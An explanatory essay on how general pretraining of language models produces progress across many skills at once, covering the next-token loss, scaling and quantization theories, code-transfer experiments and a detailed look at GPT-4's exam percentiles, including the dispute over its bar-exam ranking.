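# General pretraining as a cause of simultaneous progress across human skills

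## Pretraining, the human range and what simultaneous progress means

General pretraining is the method behind large language models such as OpenAI's GPT-4. Developers train a single model to predict text from a very wide mixture of sources, and the model gains some skill in many fields at once. Earlier AI systems, such as Go programs, improved only at the task they were built for. But from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, scores in law, biology, economics and coding rose together. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), for example, GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 scored around the 10th. OpenAI did not train GPT-4 specifically for the exams.

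Game-playing AI had already become more general before GPT-4, but in a different sense. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman play in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go within 24 hours of training, starting from random play and given only the rules (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). DeepMind used the same algorithm and network design for all three games but trained a separate instance for each, so extra training at Go had no effect on the chess instance. GPT-4 covers all the fields with one set of trained weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network), and this is what needs explaining.

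### From next-token prediction to a finished model

A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are short chunks, often a whole common word or a fragment of a rarer one. Pretraining repeats one exercise billions of times. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

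Take a lease that begins "The tenant shall pay the". If the document continues with "rent", and the model had given "rent" a probability of 0.25, the penalty (the "loss") is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. With a probability of 0.5 it would have been about 0.69. Over a text of N tokens x₁, x₂, … the training program pushes down the average loss

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token at position t, given all the tokens before it. The formula has no term for law or for biology.

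The variety comes from the training text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports the mixture used for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. The team trained it on 300 billion tokens: about 60% from a filtered crawl of the web, 22% from a more carefully chosen set of web pages, 16% from two collections of books and 3% from English Wikipedia (the shares are rounded). None of these five sources is a course in a subject such as law or biology. The team gave extra weight to the sources it judged to be of higher quality, so the model went through Wikipedia more than three times but through less than half of the filtered crawl.

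A base model has been pretrained but not trained any further. It only continues text, which makes it awkward to use, because the most likely continuation of a question is sometimes another question. Few-shot prompting is one way around this problem. The user writes some worked examples into the prompt, say five English words each followed by its French translation, then adds a sixth English word, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its weights. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as fitted into GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens, and compared this with a single example ("one-shot") and with an instruction alone ("zero-shot"). On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 64.3% with no examples to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many.

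It's unclear what the examples in a few-shot prompt do. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, but the passage doesn't indicate that exactly one word should follow, so the model also gives probability to longer continuations. GPT-3's score rose from 76.2% to 86.4% when the prompt included fill-in-the-blank examples. That looks more like identifying the task than learning a new skill. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) also leans toward this view, treating few-shot prompting as a way to activate what the model learned in pretraining. Brown and colleagues left open whether models learn some tasks from scratch in the prompt. Either way, a good few-shot score from a base model is evidence about pretraining, because the model has had no other training.

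Post-training is all the training a model receives after pretraining. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the main methods. Developers can fine-tune a model on examples from a particular field. They can also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that people prefer, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks with checkable answers such as mathematics and code.

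OpenAI compared GPT-4's base model with the version post-trained on human feedback and found that they did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exam questions. This is decent evidence that the exam skills came from pretraining, though it covers only multiple choice. OpenAI also published nothing about the model's size or the make-up of its data, so outsiders can't say which change in pretraining produced the gains. Bengio and colleagues find that improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, so an explanation of GPT-4's breadth may only partly apply to a 2026 model.

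### The human range, arrival dates and traversal times

Here, a domain is a field of skill with its own scale of human performance, such as Go, law exams or translation. The human range is the span on that scale from a beginner to the best human. It is easy to state in chess, because Elo ratings summarise players' results in one number. *The range of human intelligence*, by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, puts beginners at around 800 and the world champion at around 2800. Most domains have no comparable measure. For example, a bar exam percentile ranks a candidate among people who have already studied law, so even the lowest percentile is not a beginner's score.

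The arrival date is when AI first reaches a stated human level in a domain. Traversal time is how long AI takes to cross the human range, from its arrival date at the level of a beginner to its arrival date at the level of the best human.

Traversal time measures progress across successive systems, not the training time of any one system. After eight hours of training, AlphaZero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. The forum post *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* does not count such hours, because the first programs to play chess or Go at a weak human level had appeared decades earlier. AI Impacts counts from beginner-level programs and gives traversal times of around 50 years for chess and over 30 for Go.

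An invented example shows how the two measures differ. Suppose that tests in three domains run from 0 to 100, that a beginner scores 20, a median professional 60 and the best human 90, and that AI first reaches those scores in these years:

| Domain | Beginner (20) | Median professional (60) | Best human (90) | Traversal time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax law | year 4 | year 10 | year 14 | 10 years |
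| Chemistry | year 8 | year 10 | year 12 | 4 years |
| Translation | year 0 | year 6 | year 10 | 10 years |

AI reaches the professional level in tax law and chemistry at the same time, but it takes ten years to cross the human range in tax law and four in chemistry. Translation also takes ten years, but AI reaches each level there four years earlier than in tax law. AI is improving at all three skills from year 8 to year 10.

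People disagree about how much effort it takes to get AI from the bottom of the human range to the top. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has argued that the range is narrow, with the village idiot and Einstein close together. The usual argument for this view is that human brains are nearly identical in design, so a method good enough to reach the bottom of the range should reach the top soon after.

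AI Impacts doubts this. Harmful mutations arise in every generation, so people would differ in ability no matter how hard it is to improve a brain. The similarity of human brains therefore reveals little about the engineering effort involved. Removing a random part from an engine makes it worse, but that doesn't mean engines are easy to design. In the narrow skills AI Impacts examined, AI took on the order of decades to cross the human range. Most of those skills were board games, though, and AI Impacts allowed that general intelligence might behave differently.

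### Three claims about progress across domains

"AI got better at everything at once" can mean that AI improved in many domains during the same period, that it reached human level in all of them at the same time, or that it crossed the human range at the same speed in each. People often conflate these claims, but the quality of the evidence for them varies widely.

Simultaneous improvement is the easiest to test. A researcher can run a weaker and a stronger model on many tests and count how many scores go up, without needing a human scale. The comparison of GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 is one such test, but those models may differ in ways that OpenAI never disclosed. An earlier comparison is in some ways cleaner because size was the main thing that differed between the models. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion weights, on 300 billion tokens each. Performance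 on most tasks rose fairly smoothly with size, and so did average accuracy over 42 benchmarks, although they warned against treating that average as a rigorous measure. Some tasks lagged behind, and even the largest model struggled on ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another.

To tell whether skills reach human level at the same time, we have to compare models with people in every domain, and the evidence for simultaneous arrival is much weaker. GPT-4 scored near the 90th percentile on the bar exam but below the 5th on Codeforces, a competitive-programming site. Later models are still uneven. Bengio and colleagues report gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, alongside trouble with counting the objects in an image.

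METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, uses the 50% time horizon to compare their abilities across domains. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), this is the length of task, measured by how long human professionals need, that a model completes on its own with 50% probability. The original measurements covered software and research tasks, where the horizon had doubled about every seven months. METR then found similar exponential trends in other domains, but at different absolute levels. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

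Because of those gaps, domains that improve at the same rate can still reach the same time horizon years apart. Suppose that horizons in two domains both double every seven months and that one is a hundred times shorter than the other. A factor of 100 is about 6.6 doublings, so the domain that is behind reaches any given horizon nearly four years later. With a doubling time of four months, which METR thought possible for 2024, the delay is a little over two years.

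The claim that AI crosses the human range at the same speed in different skills is the hardest to check, because it needs a date for each end of each range. AI Impacts has gathered such histories one domain at a time, and its *Range of human performance* lists chess, Go, draughts, StarCraft and the detection of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. For the skills of language models, one end of the range is often missing. GPT-4 solved 67.0% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of Python tasks, and GPT-3.5 solved 48.1%, but OpenAI gave no score for a novice or an expert programmer that would place either figure in the human range. Even if AI improved at the same rate in every skill, it would probably take longer to cross some human ranges than others, because some are probably wider.

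### Why the cause matters for takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff is a short one, but writers disagree about how short. In definitions collected by AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff fast only if it lasts minutes to days, while the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls it slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. In a continuous takeoff, capability stays close to what past progress would have led people to expect, and no single project leaps far ahead of the rest. A takeoff can be both fast and continuous. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this combination to the face of Mount Everest, which rises without a break but is very steep.

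The cause of simultaneous progress affects how much warning people get. If general pretraining improves many skills at once, a single larger run can advance AI in law, chemistry and programming together, and there may be only a short period in which AI is strong in a few occupations and weak in the rest. The length of that period depends on how uneven AI's abilities are across domains and how much each new model improves. Broad improvements aren't necessarily large, since a new model could be better at everything by an amount that nobody would notice.

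If instead each domain needs its own training, as chess and Go did for AlphaZero, some professions will encounter capable AI well before others. Post-training on automatically checkable tasks could make progress more or less simultaneous, depending on whether skill gained in mathematics and code transfers to work that can't be checked automatically.

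## How one training objective teaches many skills

The pretraining loss is an average over every token in the training text. Sorting the tokens by domain and averaging within each domain first gives the same number:

L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … = Σ wᵢLᵢ

Here wᵢ is the data share of domain i (the fraction of all training tokens that comes from it), and Lᵢ is the model's average loss on those tokens. The shares add up to 1.

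Suppose legal text makes up 1% of the tokens and recipes make up 0.5%. If the model gets better at contracts and its loss on legal text falls by 0.4, the total loss L falls by 0.004. The same improvement on recipes lowers L by 0.002. Both amounts are tiny, but training can make both improvements together, because each update to the weights is calculated to lower the loss on a whole batch of mixed text. Nobody has to list the skills in advance, since any skill that helps predict some of the text lowers L, and lowers it more if it is needed more often.

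A single training objective doesn't guarantee progress in every skill. The total loss can fall while the loss in one domain rises, and skills may compete for the model's fixed number of weights. A skill that never helps predict text doesn't lower the loss.

### What the next word requires

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a text that begins "2534 + 7261 =", where the correct continuation is 9795. A table of answers for every pair of four-digit numbers would need 81 million entries, so a model with limited capacity does better to learn to add.

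Predicting the next word takes different skills in different sentences. The text "Anna lent Tom her umbrella. The next morning it was raining, so she rang" is likely to continue with "Tom". To predict that, a model has to keep track of who has the umbrella and connect rain with wanting it back. In a passage from GPT-2's training text, a speaker says he hates the word "perfume" and that it's somewhat better in French. The next word is "parfum", which is hard to predict without knowing a little French.

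A model can lower its loss on all three without mastering any of them. For example, a model that guesses only among numbers after an equals sign will have a much lower loss than one that guesses from the whole vocabulary, even if it can't do the sum. A falling loss is therefore only weak evidence that a model can do sums, so researchers have to test the skill itself.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

At the time of GPT-2, researchers usually built question-answering systems by collecting thousands of questions with answers and training on them. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019) argued that a language model could learn such tasks without this step. Any worked example can be written as text, with the instruction, document and question followed by the answer. Training on the task lowers the loss on the answer tokens, while pretraining on the same text lowers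 the loss on all the tokens, including the answer. A model that predicted every token as well as possible would therefore also do the task as well as possible.

The argument applies only to a perfect predictor, which no training run produces. In preliminary experiments, Radford and colleagues found that sufficiently large models learned several tasks this way, but much more slowly than with direct training. They also had to assume that ordinary web pages contain enough accidental worked examples, like the one about perfume.

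To test this, OpenAI trained GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on about 8 million documents linked from Reddit, then gave it standard tests without further training. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation about a passage, GPT-2 scored 55 on F1, which measures how closely answers match reference answers on a scale of 0 to 100. People score 89. GPT-2 matched or beat three of four baseline systems that had trained on at least 127,000 CoQA questions. Some of CoQA's passages were in GPT-2's training text, but this added only about 0.5 to 1 point to its score.

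GPT-2 was much worse at other tasks. Radford and colleagues got it to summarise news articles by adding "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") at the end, and the summaries scored barely higher than three sentences picked at random from the article. Without the "TL;DR:" the score fell by 6.4 points, so the model had learned something about what usually follows those letters. It correctly answered 4.1% of the factual questions in Natural Questions.

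GPT-3 used much the same method with a model more than a hundred times larger. It scored 81.5 on CoQA with no worked examples in the prompt and 85.0 with several. On Natural Questions it scored 29.9% with worked examples in the prompt, which GPT-2 also had, against 36.6% for a system trained on the task. On HellaSwag, a test of picking the best ending to a story or a set of instructions, GPT-3 scored 79.3% and people score 95.6%. Brown and colleagues found that larger models gained more from examples in the prompt. On LAMBADA, fill-in-the-blank examples raised GPT-3's score by about 10 points but lowered the smallest model's by almost 20.

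These results show that a model can become useful at many tasks without training on any one of them, but not whether getting better at one task helped with another.

### The quantization model

Michaud and colleagues proposed that a model's knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact, an algorithm or some other basic skill, and a model either has it or lacks it. Some quanta help with far more predictions than others, and in their theory a well-trained model learns the most useful ones first.

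They also assume that usefulness follows a power law. If we rank the quanta from most to least used, the share of predictions that need the k-th one is

pₖ ∝ 1/k^(α+1)

where α is a positive constant. With α = 1, the tenth quantum comes up a hundredth as often as the first.

In the simplest version, each prediction needs exactly one quantum. The loss is b on predictions whose quantum the model has not learned and a on the rest. After the model has learned n quanta, its average loss is a plus (b − a) times the share of predictions that need a quantum it has not learned. That share shrinks roughly as 1/n^α, so the total loss also follows a power law, matching the pattern that experiments on increasingly large models had found.

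The number of quanta a model learns depends on its size and the amount of training data. Suppose a model needs τ examples of a quantum to learn it. Out of D training examples, about D × pₖ involve quantum k, so the model learns that quantum once D × pₖ reaches τ. If each quantum takes up C of the model's weights, a model with N weights has room for N/C quanta.

Here is an example with α = 1, a = 0, b = 1 and τ = 100, for a model with plenty of room:

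| Quantum | Share of predictions that need it | Training examples before the model learns it | Total loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 61% | about 160 | 0.39 |
| 10th | 0.61% | about 16,000 | 0.058 |
| 100th | 0.0061% | about 1.6 million | 0.0060 |

When the model learns the 100th quantum, its loss on the predictions that need it drops from 1 to 0. Someone testing only that skill would see the model go from complete failure to complete success. But the total loss falls by only 1%, from 0.0061 to 0.0060, and on a graph of the total, this drop and all the others would blend into a smooth curve.

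The example also shows how a model can improve in several subjects at once without any transfer between them. Suppose that the 90 quanta ranked 11th to 100th divide equally between law, biology and coding, and that each helps with only one subject. A model that goes from 10 quanta to 100 gains 30 in each subject, and its scores in all three go up. Michaud and colleagues similarly note that performance on a single task rises gradually if the quanta it needs are far apart in the ranking, and suddenly if they are close together.

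This description works on a dataset that Michaud and colleagues built to fit it. The dataset had 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed a power law. In each subtask, a small network had to tell whether a particular set of 3 bits, out of 100, contained an odd or even number of ones. The networks learned the subtasks roughly from most to least frequent. They learned each one abruptly, but the average loss fell smoothly.

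The evidence from language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on individual tokens in Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes. On some tokens the loss dropped suddenly at a particular size, but on most it fell at several sizes. Perhaps those tokens need several quanta. But gradual learning would look much the same, and Michaud and colleagues say discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption. They also grouped 10,000 of the smallest model's predictions by whether the model seemed to use the same internal mechanisms to make them. One group consisted of predictions that continue a numerical sequence. The group sizes followed a power law with an exponent of about −1.24. The theory predicted −1.08, but the measurement was uncertain by at least 0.2.

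Later work gives the quantization model mixed support. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the model can accurately predict how loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how quickly it falls with training steps. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the theory typically treats skills as independent, when some may build on others. Researchers still find it useful as an idealisation. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses it to explain why a more expressive network design can improve scaling, and *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to explain why the benefit of a larger model depends on how much distinct text is available. In the latter explanation, repeating the same text doesn't supply any new rare skills.

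In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) offer a competing explanation of the smooth curves. They measure how quickly the correlation between tokens in a text fades with distance and how much a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token, then use these two statistics to predict how fast loss falls with more data. Their formula has no free parameters, and it closely matched results from models they trained from scratch on two datasets. If these statistics are enough to predict the curve, the curve is poor evidence that models learn in discrete pieces.

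### Does training in one domain help in another?

The most direct test of transfer is to change the training mixture and measure performance in domains the change didn't target. Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) did this with computer code in *To Code, or Not to Code?*. In one experiment, they trained six 470-million-weight models from scratch on 200 billion tokens each, varying only the share of code. They tested the models on 11 benchmarks of reasoning in ordinary language and two sets of factual questions.

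| Share of code | Reasoning in words, relative to no code | Factual knowledge, relative to no code |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | +3.4% | −3.4% |
| 75% | still above the no-code model | −31% |
| 100% | −18.3% | −86% |

The model trained on 25% code had seen a quarter less ordinary text than the model trained on none, yet it reasoned slightly better in natural language. That is hard to explain if skills are entirely separate. The results for factual knowledge did fit the separate-skills view, since the model never learned what the missing text would have taught it.

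The order of training made a bigger difference. Aryabumi and colleagues trained one model on 400 billion tokens of text. They trained another on 200 billion tokens of code and markup, then on 200 billion tokens of a mixture of 90% text and 10% code. The second model's score on the reasoning benchmarks was 8.8% higher in relative terms, enough to raise a score of 50 to about 54, although it was trained on less than half as much ordinary text. The improvement is real but much smaller than the jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 on the bar exam.

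Later studies broadly support training on a moderate amount of code, but with more exceptions. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) pooled results from existing models and estimated that the best share of code for reasoning in words is 15–25%. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared shares of 25%, 35% and 45%. More code went with better results on science questions and social reasoning but seemed to hurt reasoning about the physical world. The effect varied even between tests of the same kind. In models with a billion weights, more code went with lower scores on two tests of language inference (correlations of −0.53 and −0.68) and slightly higher scores on a third (0.25). These correlations are based on only three shares, and *The Magic Correlations* warns that results from small models may not carry over to larger ones.

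Transfer can also extend to tasks that have little to do with language. In *What do Large Language Models Learn beyond Language?*, Madasu and Srivastava (2022) tested networks on 19 tasks, such as finding the median of a list or spotting palindromes. They trained two versions of each network on up to 10,000 examples per task, one already pretrained on text and the other starting from random weights. The pretrained versions did better on most tasks, and the versions without pretraining didn't learn palindromes or anagrams at all. Smaller networks without pretraining did somewhat better than large ones but still fell well short of the pretrained networks, so the gap wasn't just due to having too many weights for too little data.

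It's less clear what transferred. Pretraining on children's stories helped, though such stories are unlikely to explain what a palindrome is. Text with the words of each sentence shuffled worked almost as well as normal text, and I hesitate to call what the networks learned from it a skill. Pretraining may simply leave the weights in a state from which many tasks are easier to learn. It didn't always help, however. On some easy tasks, networks without pretraining did better when examples were scarce, and no network learned to subtract and divide reliably. The networks were mostly of the BERT type, which learns by filling in blanks instead of predicting the next token, so the results apply only indirectly to models like GPT-3.

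*Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) finds that pretraining networks on sequences generated by simple algorithms can improve their algorithmic reasoning, and that which kinds of reasoning improve depends on the kind of sequence.

### Which documents a model draws on

Another approach is to start from a model's answer and look for the training text that influenced it. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) did this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* using influence functions, which estimate how the probability of an answer would change if one document were missing from the training data. Measuring this directly would mean retraining the model without each document, which would take far too much computation.

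They applied the method to two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, and to a sample of 5 million pretraining documents. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones. The mathematical questions were simple and covered two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, and linear equations.

The answers to factual questions often appeared in the 500 most influential documents (for 55% of questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger). The answers to mathematical questions appeared there only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger. The influential documents for mathematical questions tended to show a method instead. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 included documents that calculate a slope in code or algebra. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence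 the others, even though the numbers differed.

This is good evidence that the models learned procedures they could apply to new numbers, but much weaker evidence of transfer between domains. Documents that influenced one type of problem mostly had no matching influence on another, even within school mathematics. Code was over-represented among the influential documents for reasoning, which might suggest a more general effect, but Ruis and colleagues leave open whether any kind of text teaches several types of reasoning at once.

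Ruis and colleagues also sampled only a small part of the training data, so the most influential documents for reasoning could be missing from their sample. They think this is unlikely because the sample contained answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, and the documents with those answers ranked low in influence.

### Many separate skills or a few shared ones

A sceptic could accept nearly all of this and still say that a language model is mostly a large collection of separate skills. On this view, the model gets better at law and biology by learning more about each separately. The two skills improve together because the same training run covers both subjects and a larger model has room for more of each. The quantization model, in its simplest form, is a precise version of this view.

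Rising scores across many exams can't show whether skills are learned separately or transfer to one another, because both views predict them. A better experiment would add text in one domain while keeping the amount in every other domain fixed. If skills are separate, scores in the other domains should stay the same, or drop a little if the model runs out of capacity. If there is transfer, some of those scores should rise. Aryabumi and colleagues came close to this, but they kept the total fixed, so code replaced text. Code also contains comments and documentation in English, which might account for some of the gain. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) uses matching instructions in natural language and code, and makes controlled changes to the code. That design could help here, but the paper fine-tunes existing models, so it doesn't test pretraining directly.

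The timing of learning can also help show whether skills are separate. If they are, when a model learns a rare skill should depend on how often that skill comes up in the training text. With transfer, the model could learn it earlier because it had already learned part of it from related text. Researchers could also test this by disabling parts of a trained network. Disabling one part should remove a narrow skill if skills are separate, but impair several domains at once if they rely on the same parts.

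On present evidence, the sceptic is probably right about facts and about much of the simultaneous progress. Transfer in reasoning seems real but modest. However, most of the controlled experiments used models far smaller than GPT-4, and larger models may share more between domains. That would fit earlier work, cited by Ruis and colleagues, in which larger models drew on text more abstractly related to their answers, but nobody has published the mixture experiments at GPT-4's scale.

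## The GPT-4 exam results and what crossed the human range

The best-known evidence of GPT-4's broad skill comes from exams written for people. In early 2023 OpenAI gave the same exams to GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and compared their scores with those of human candidates. The results show which skills had reached the middle of the human range by then, but for most skills they don't show when that happened.

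### How OpenAI ran the exams

The exams were official past papers or practice exams from study guides published in 2022 and 2023. They included US university admission tests, Advanced Placement (AP) exams for high-school students, the bar exam and three levels of sommelier theory. OpenAI did no training aimed at these exams, but some of the questions had appeared in the training data. It therefore scored each exam with and without those questions and reported the lower result.

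For multiple-choice questions, the prompt contained solved questions in a similar format, each with an explanation. The model then wrote its own explanation and chose a letter. For most exams, OpenAI refined its method on one paper, then ran a second paper once for the final score. It also ran each written question only once. OpenAI had contractors with experience grading similar essays mark the essays that tested writing quality, and it marked the other written answers itself against the official guidelines.

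The last step was to turn marks into percentiles. On the quantitative part of the GRE, a test for applicants to graduate school, GPT-4 got 82.5% of the questions right. The official formula multiplies that fraction by 40 and adds 130, which gives 163, or about the 80th percentile in published score tables. AP percentiles are less precise because the exams have only five grades. About 14% of AP Art History candidates get the top grade, so a model with that grade could be anywhere from the 86th percentile to the 100th.

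A percentile also depends on who takes the exam. The median student in AP Psychology is probably much further from the top of the field than the median entrant in a biology olympiad semifinal, so scoring above the median on both exams doesn't show equal ability in psychology and biology.

### Which exams crossed the median

Here are 12 of the exams, with each model's score and percentile:

| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
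|---|---|---|
| AP Art History | 5 of 5 (86th–100th) | 5 of 5 (86th–100th) |
| SAT Math (university admission) | 590 of 800 (70th) | 700 of 800 (89th) |
| GRE Verbal | 154 of 170 (63rd) | 169 of 170 (99th) |
| AP Biology | 4 of 5 (62nd–85th) | 5 of 5 (85th–100th) |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 149 (40th) | 163 (88th) |
| AP Macroeconomics | 2 of 5 (33rd–48th) | 5 of 5 (84th–100th) |
| US biology olympiad semifinal | 43 of 150 (31st–33rd) | 87 of 150 (99th–100th) |
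| GRE Quantitative | 147 of 170 (25th) | 163 of 170 (80th) |
| Uniform Bar Exam | 213 of 400 (10th) | 298 of 400 (90th) |
| AP Calculus BC | 1 of 5 (0–7th) | 4 of 5 (43rd–59th) |
| AP English Literature | 2 of 5 (8th–22nd) | 2 of 5 (8th–22nd) |
| AMC 10 (school maths contest) | 36 of 150 (10th–19th) | 30 of 150 (6th–12th) |

OpenAI gave percentiles for 26 exams. Taking the lower end of each percentile band, GPT-3.5 was already at or above the human median on 12 of them. GPT-4 passed the median on eight more: the bar exam, the LSAT, GRE Quantitative, the biology olympiad, and AP Chemistry, Macroeconomics, Physics 2 and Statistics. It was still below the median on the other six, which were Codeforces (competitive programming), AP Calculus BC, both AP English exams and two maths contests, the AMC 10 and AMC 12.

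The count doesn't depend much on how we read the bands. Using the upper end of each band gives 14 exams already at the median, eight newly past it and four below. Image input doesn't change the count either. GPT-3.5 couldn't take images as input, and on AP Statistics it often replied that it couldn't answer without the graph. But a version of GPT-4 without image input passed the median on the same 20 exams.

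So the exams didn't all reach the human median together. Comparing just two models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, makes any crossing between them look like part of a single event. If OpenAI had released many models in between, and each exam's percentile had risen in a straight line from GPT-3.5's to GPT-4's, the LSAT would have crossed the median about a fifth of the way along, macroeconomics a third, the bar exam half and chemistry a little later. Percentiles don't rise in straight lines, but with more releases the eight crossings would hardly have coincided. The 12 earlier crossings could be spread over a much longer period, and we can't date them from OpenAI's results, which don't include GPT-3.

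*GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) gives a longer series of scores, for successive OpenAI models on the multiple-choice half of the bar exam. Guessing gets 25% on that half, and the average student gets 68%. GPT-3 was the first to score consistently above chance, with 34.2%. Two versions of GPT-3.5 got 45.1% and 49.2%, and GPT-4 got 75.7%. The step to GPT-4 was by far the largest, but by then models had been above chance for some time.

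The evidence for simultaneous improvement is stronger than the evidence for simultaneous arrival. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, 18 of the 26 scores rose, seven stayed the same and one fell. Three of the seven were already at the top AP grade and could not rise. Another three were on the exams that test writing most directly: GRE Writing, AP English Language and AP English Literature. The score that fell was on the AMC 10, while the score on the AMC 12, which covers harder material, doubled from 30 to 60. Each contest has only 25 questions, so neither change is strong evidence.

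### What post-training added

In OpenAI's comparison of GPT-4 before and after post-training, the base model averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice sections and the post-trained model 74.0%.

| Multiple-choice section | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry | 58.3% | 71.7% |
| AMC 12 | 20.0% | 32.0% |
| GRE Quantitative | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| LSAT | 67.0% | 72.0% |
| AP Biology | 98.3% | 96.7% |
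| SAT Math | 91.4% | 86.2% |
| AP Calculus BC | 66.7% | 57.8% |
| AP Microeconomics | 90.0% | 76.7% |

The averages are close, but scores on single exams differ widely. The post-trained model scored higher than the base model on 13 of the 28 sections and lower on 15. There's no obvious pattern by subject, since the post-trained model did better on GRE Quantitative but worse on SAT Math. Much of this is probably noise. AP Microeconomics has 30 multiple-choice questions, so a fall from 90.0% to 76.7% means four fewer correct answers.

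The exam skills seem to have come mostly from pretraining, but post-training mattered elsewhere. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model avoids popular misconceptions, the GPT-4 base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and post-training then improved its score a lot.

OpenAI left written answers out of the comparison because its method of collecting them probably favours a model that follows instructions. It also reported no base-model scores for GPT-3.5, so some of the difference between the two models could still come from how OpenAI post-trained GPT-3.5.

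### The dispute over the bar exam

The bar exam had the largest jump in percentile of any exam in the set and became the most widely quoted result, but its percentile is also the least certain. Half of the exam's 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from six essays and two longer practical tasks, such as drafting a legal memo. Katz and colleagues, who ran the exam for OpenAI, scored GPT-4 at 297 (OpenAI reports 298). Most states that use the exam set the pass mark between 260 and 270.

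In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) accepted that total at first and asked what percentile it corresponded to. The exam's administrators don't publish percentiles, and OpenAI didn't explain where its figure came from. A score near 300 falls at about the 90th percentile on a chart for the February 2019 exam in Illinois. But most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score much lower than the July candidates. The median was about 264 in February and 282 in July.

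Martínez then placed GPT-4 among other groups:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and practical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The first two rows use the Illinois charts. For first-time candidates, Martínez had to estimate the distribution. He assumed that scores follow a normal curve, took the average (287.6) from official data and worked out the spread from the pass rate in New York. About 31% of first-time candidates then score below 270, the most common pass mark, and about 62% score below GPT-4. That means 31% of all first-time candidates pass with a lower score than GPT-4's, out of the 69% who pass at all, and 31/69 is 45%. (Martínez's abstract gives the 48th percentile for this group,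 but his tables and this arithmetic give the 45th.)

Martínez also questioned the essay marks themselves. The graders were lawyers but not trained bar examiners. They compared GPT-4's answers with sample "good" answers, whose own marks are unknown, instead of following the official grading guidelines, and they knew at first which answers came from GPT-4. If they marked the essays nine points too high, GPT-4's essay score would drop from the 42nd percentile of first-time candidates to the 24th. GPT-4 did poorly on the other writing exams, which gives some reason to suspect that the marks were too generous. The multiple-choice score is much more reliable. When Martínez repeated that half of the exam, GPT-4 got 75.6% of the questions right, almost exactly the original result.

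In Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (May 2023), original researchers Katz and Bommarito responded to an early version of this critique. They stood by the 90th percentile and called it conservative. They said they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and compared it with candidates from before the pandemic, which may have set back law students' learning. In their final paper, Katz and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't replicate the official grading process. But they argued that they had marked cautiously, that outside lawyers who checked samples gave equal or higher marks, and that any error was unlikely to change the conclusion that GPT-4 passed.

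GPT-4 almost certainly passed the bar exam, because its total was well above the usual pass mark. But the reply to Martínez doesn't address the main objection, which was about the repeat candidates in February. The pandemic can't have distorted Martínez's July chart, which is from 2018. Comparisons with July candidates and with first-time candidates are fairer, and they place GPT-4 somewhat above the median instead of near the top.

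The improvement over GPT-3.5 is still large. Among first-time candidates, Martínez puts GPT-3.5 at about the 2nd percentile and GPT-4 at the 62nd. But whether GPT-4 crossed the median depends on the comparison group. If we compare it only with people who passed the bar exam, it falls below the median, which leaves seven exams where it newly crossed the median and seven where it is still below.

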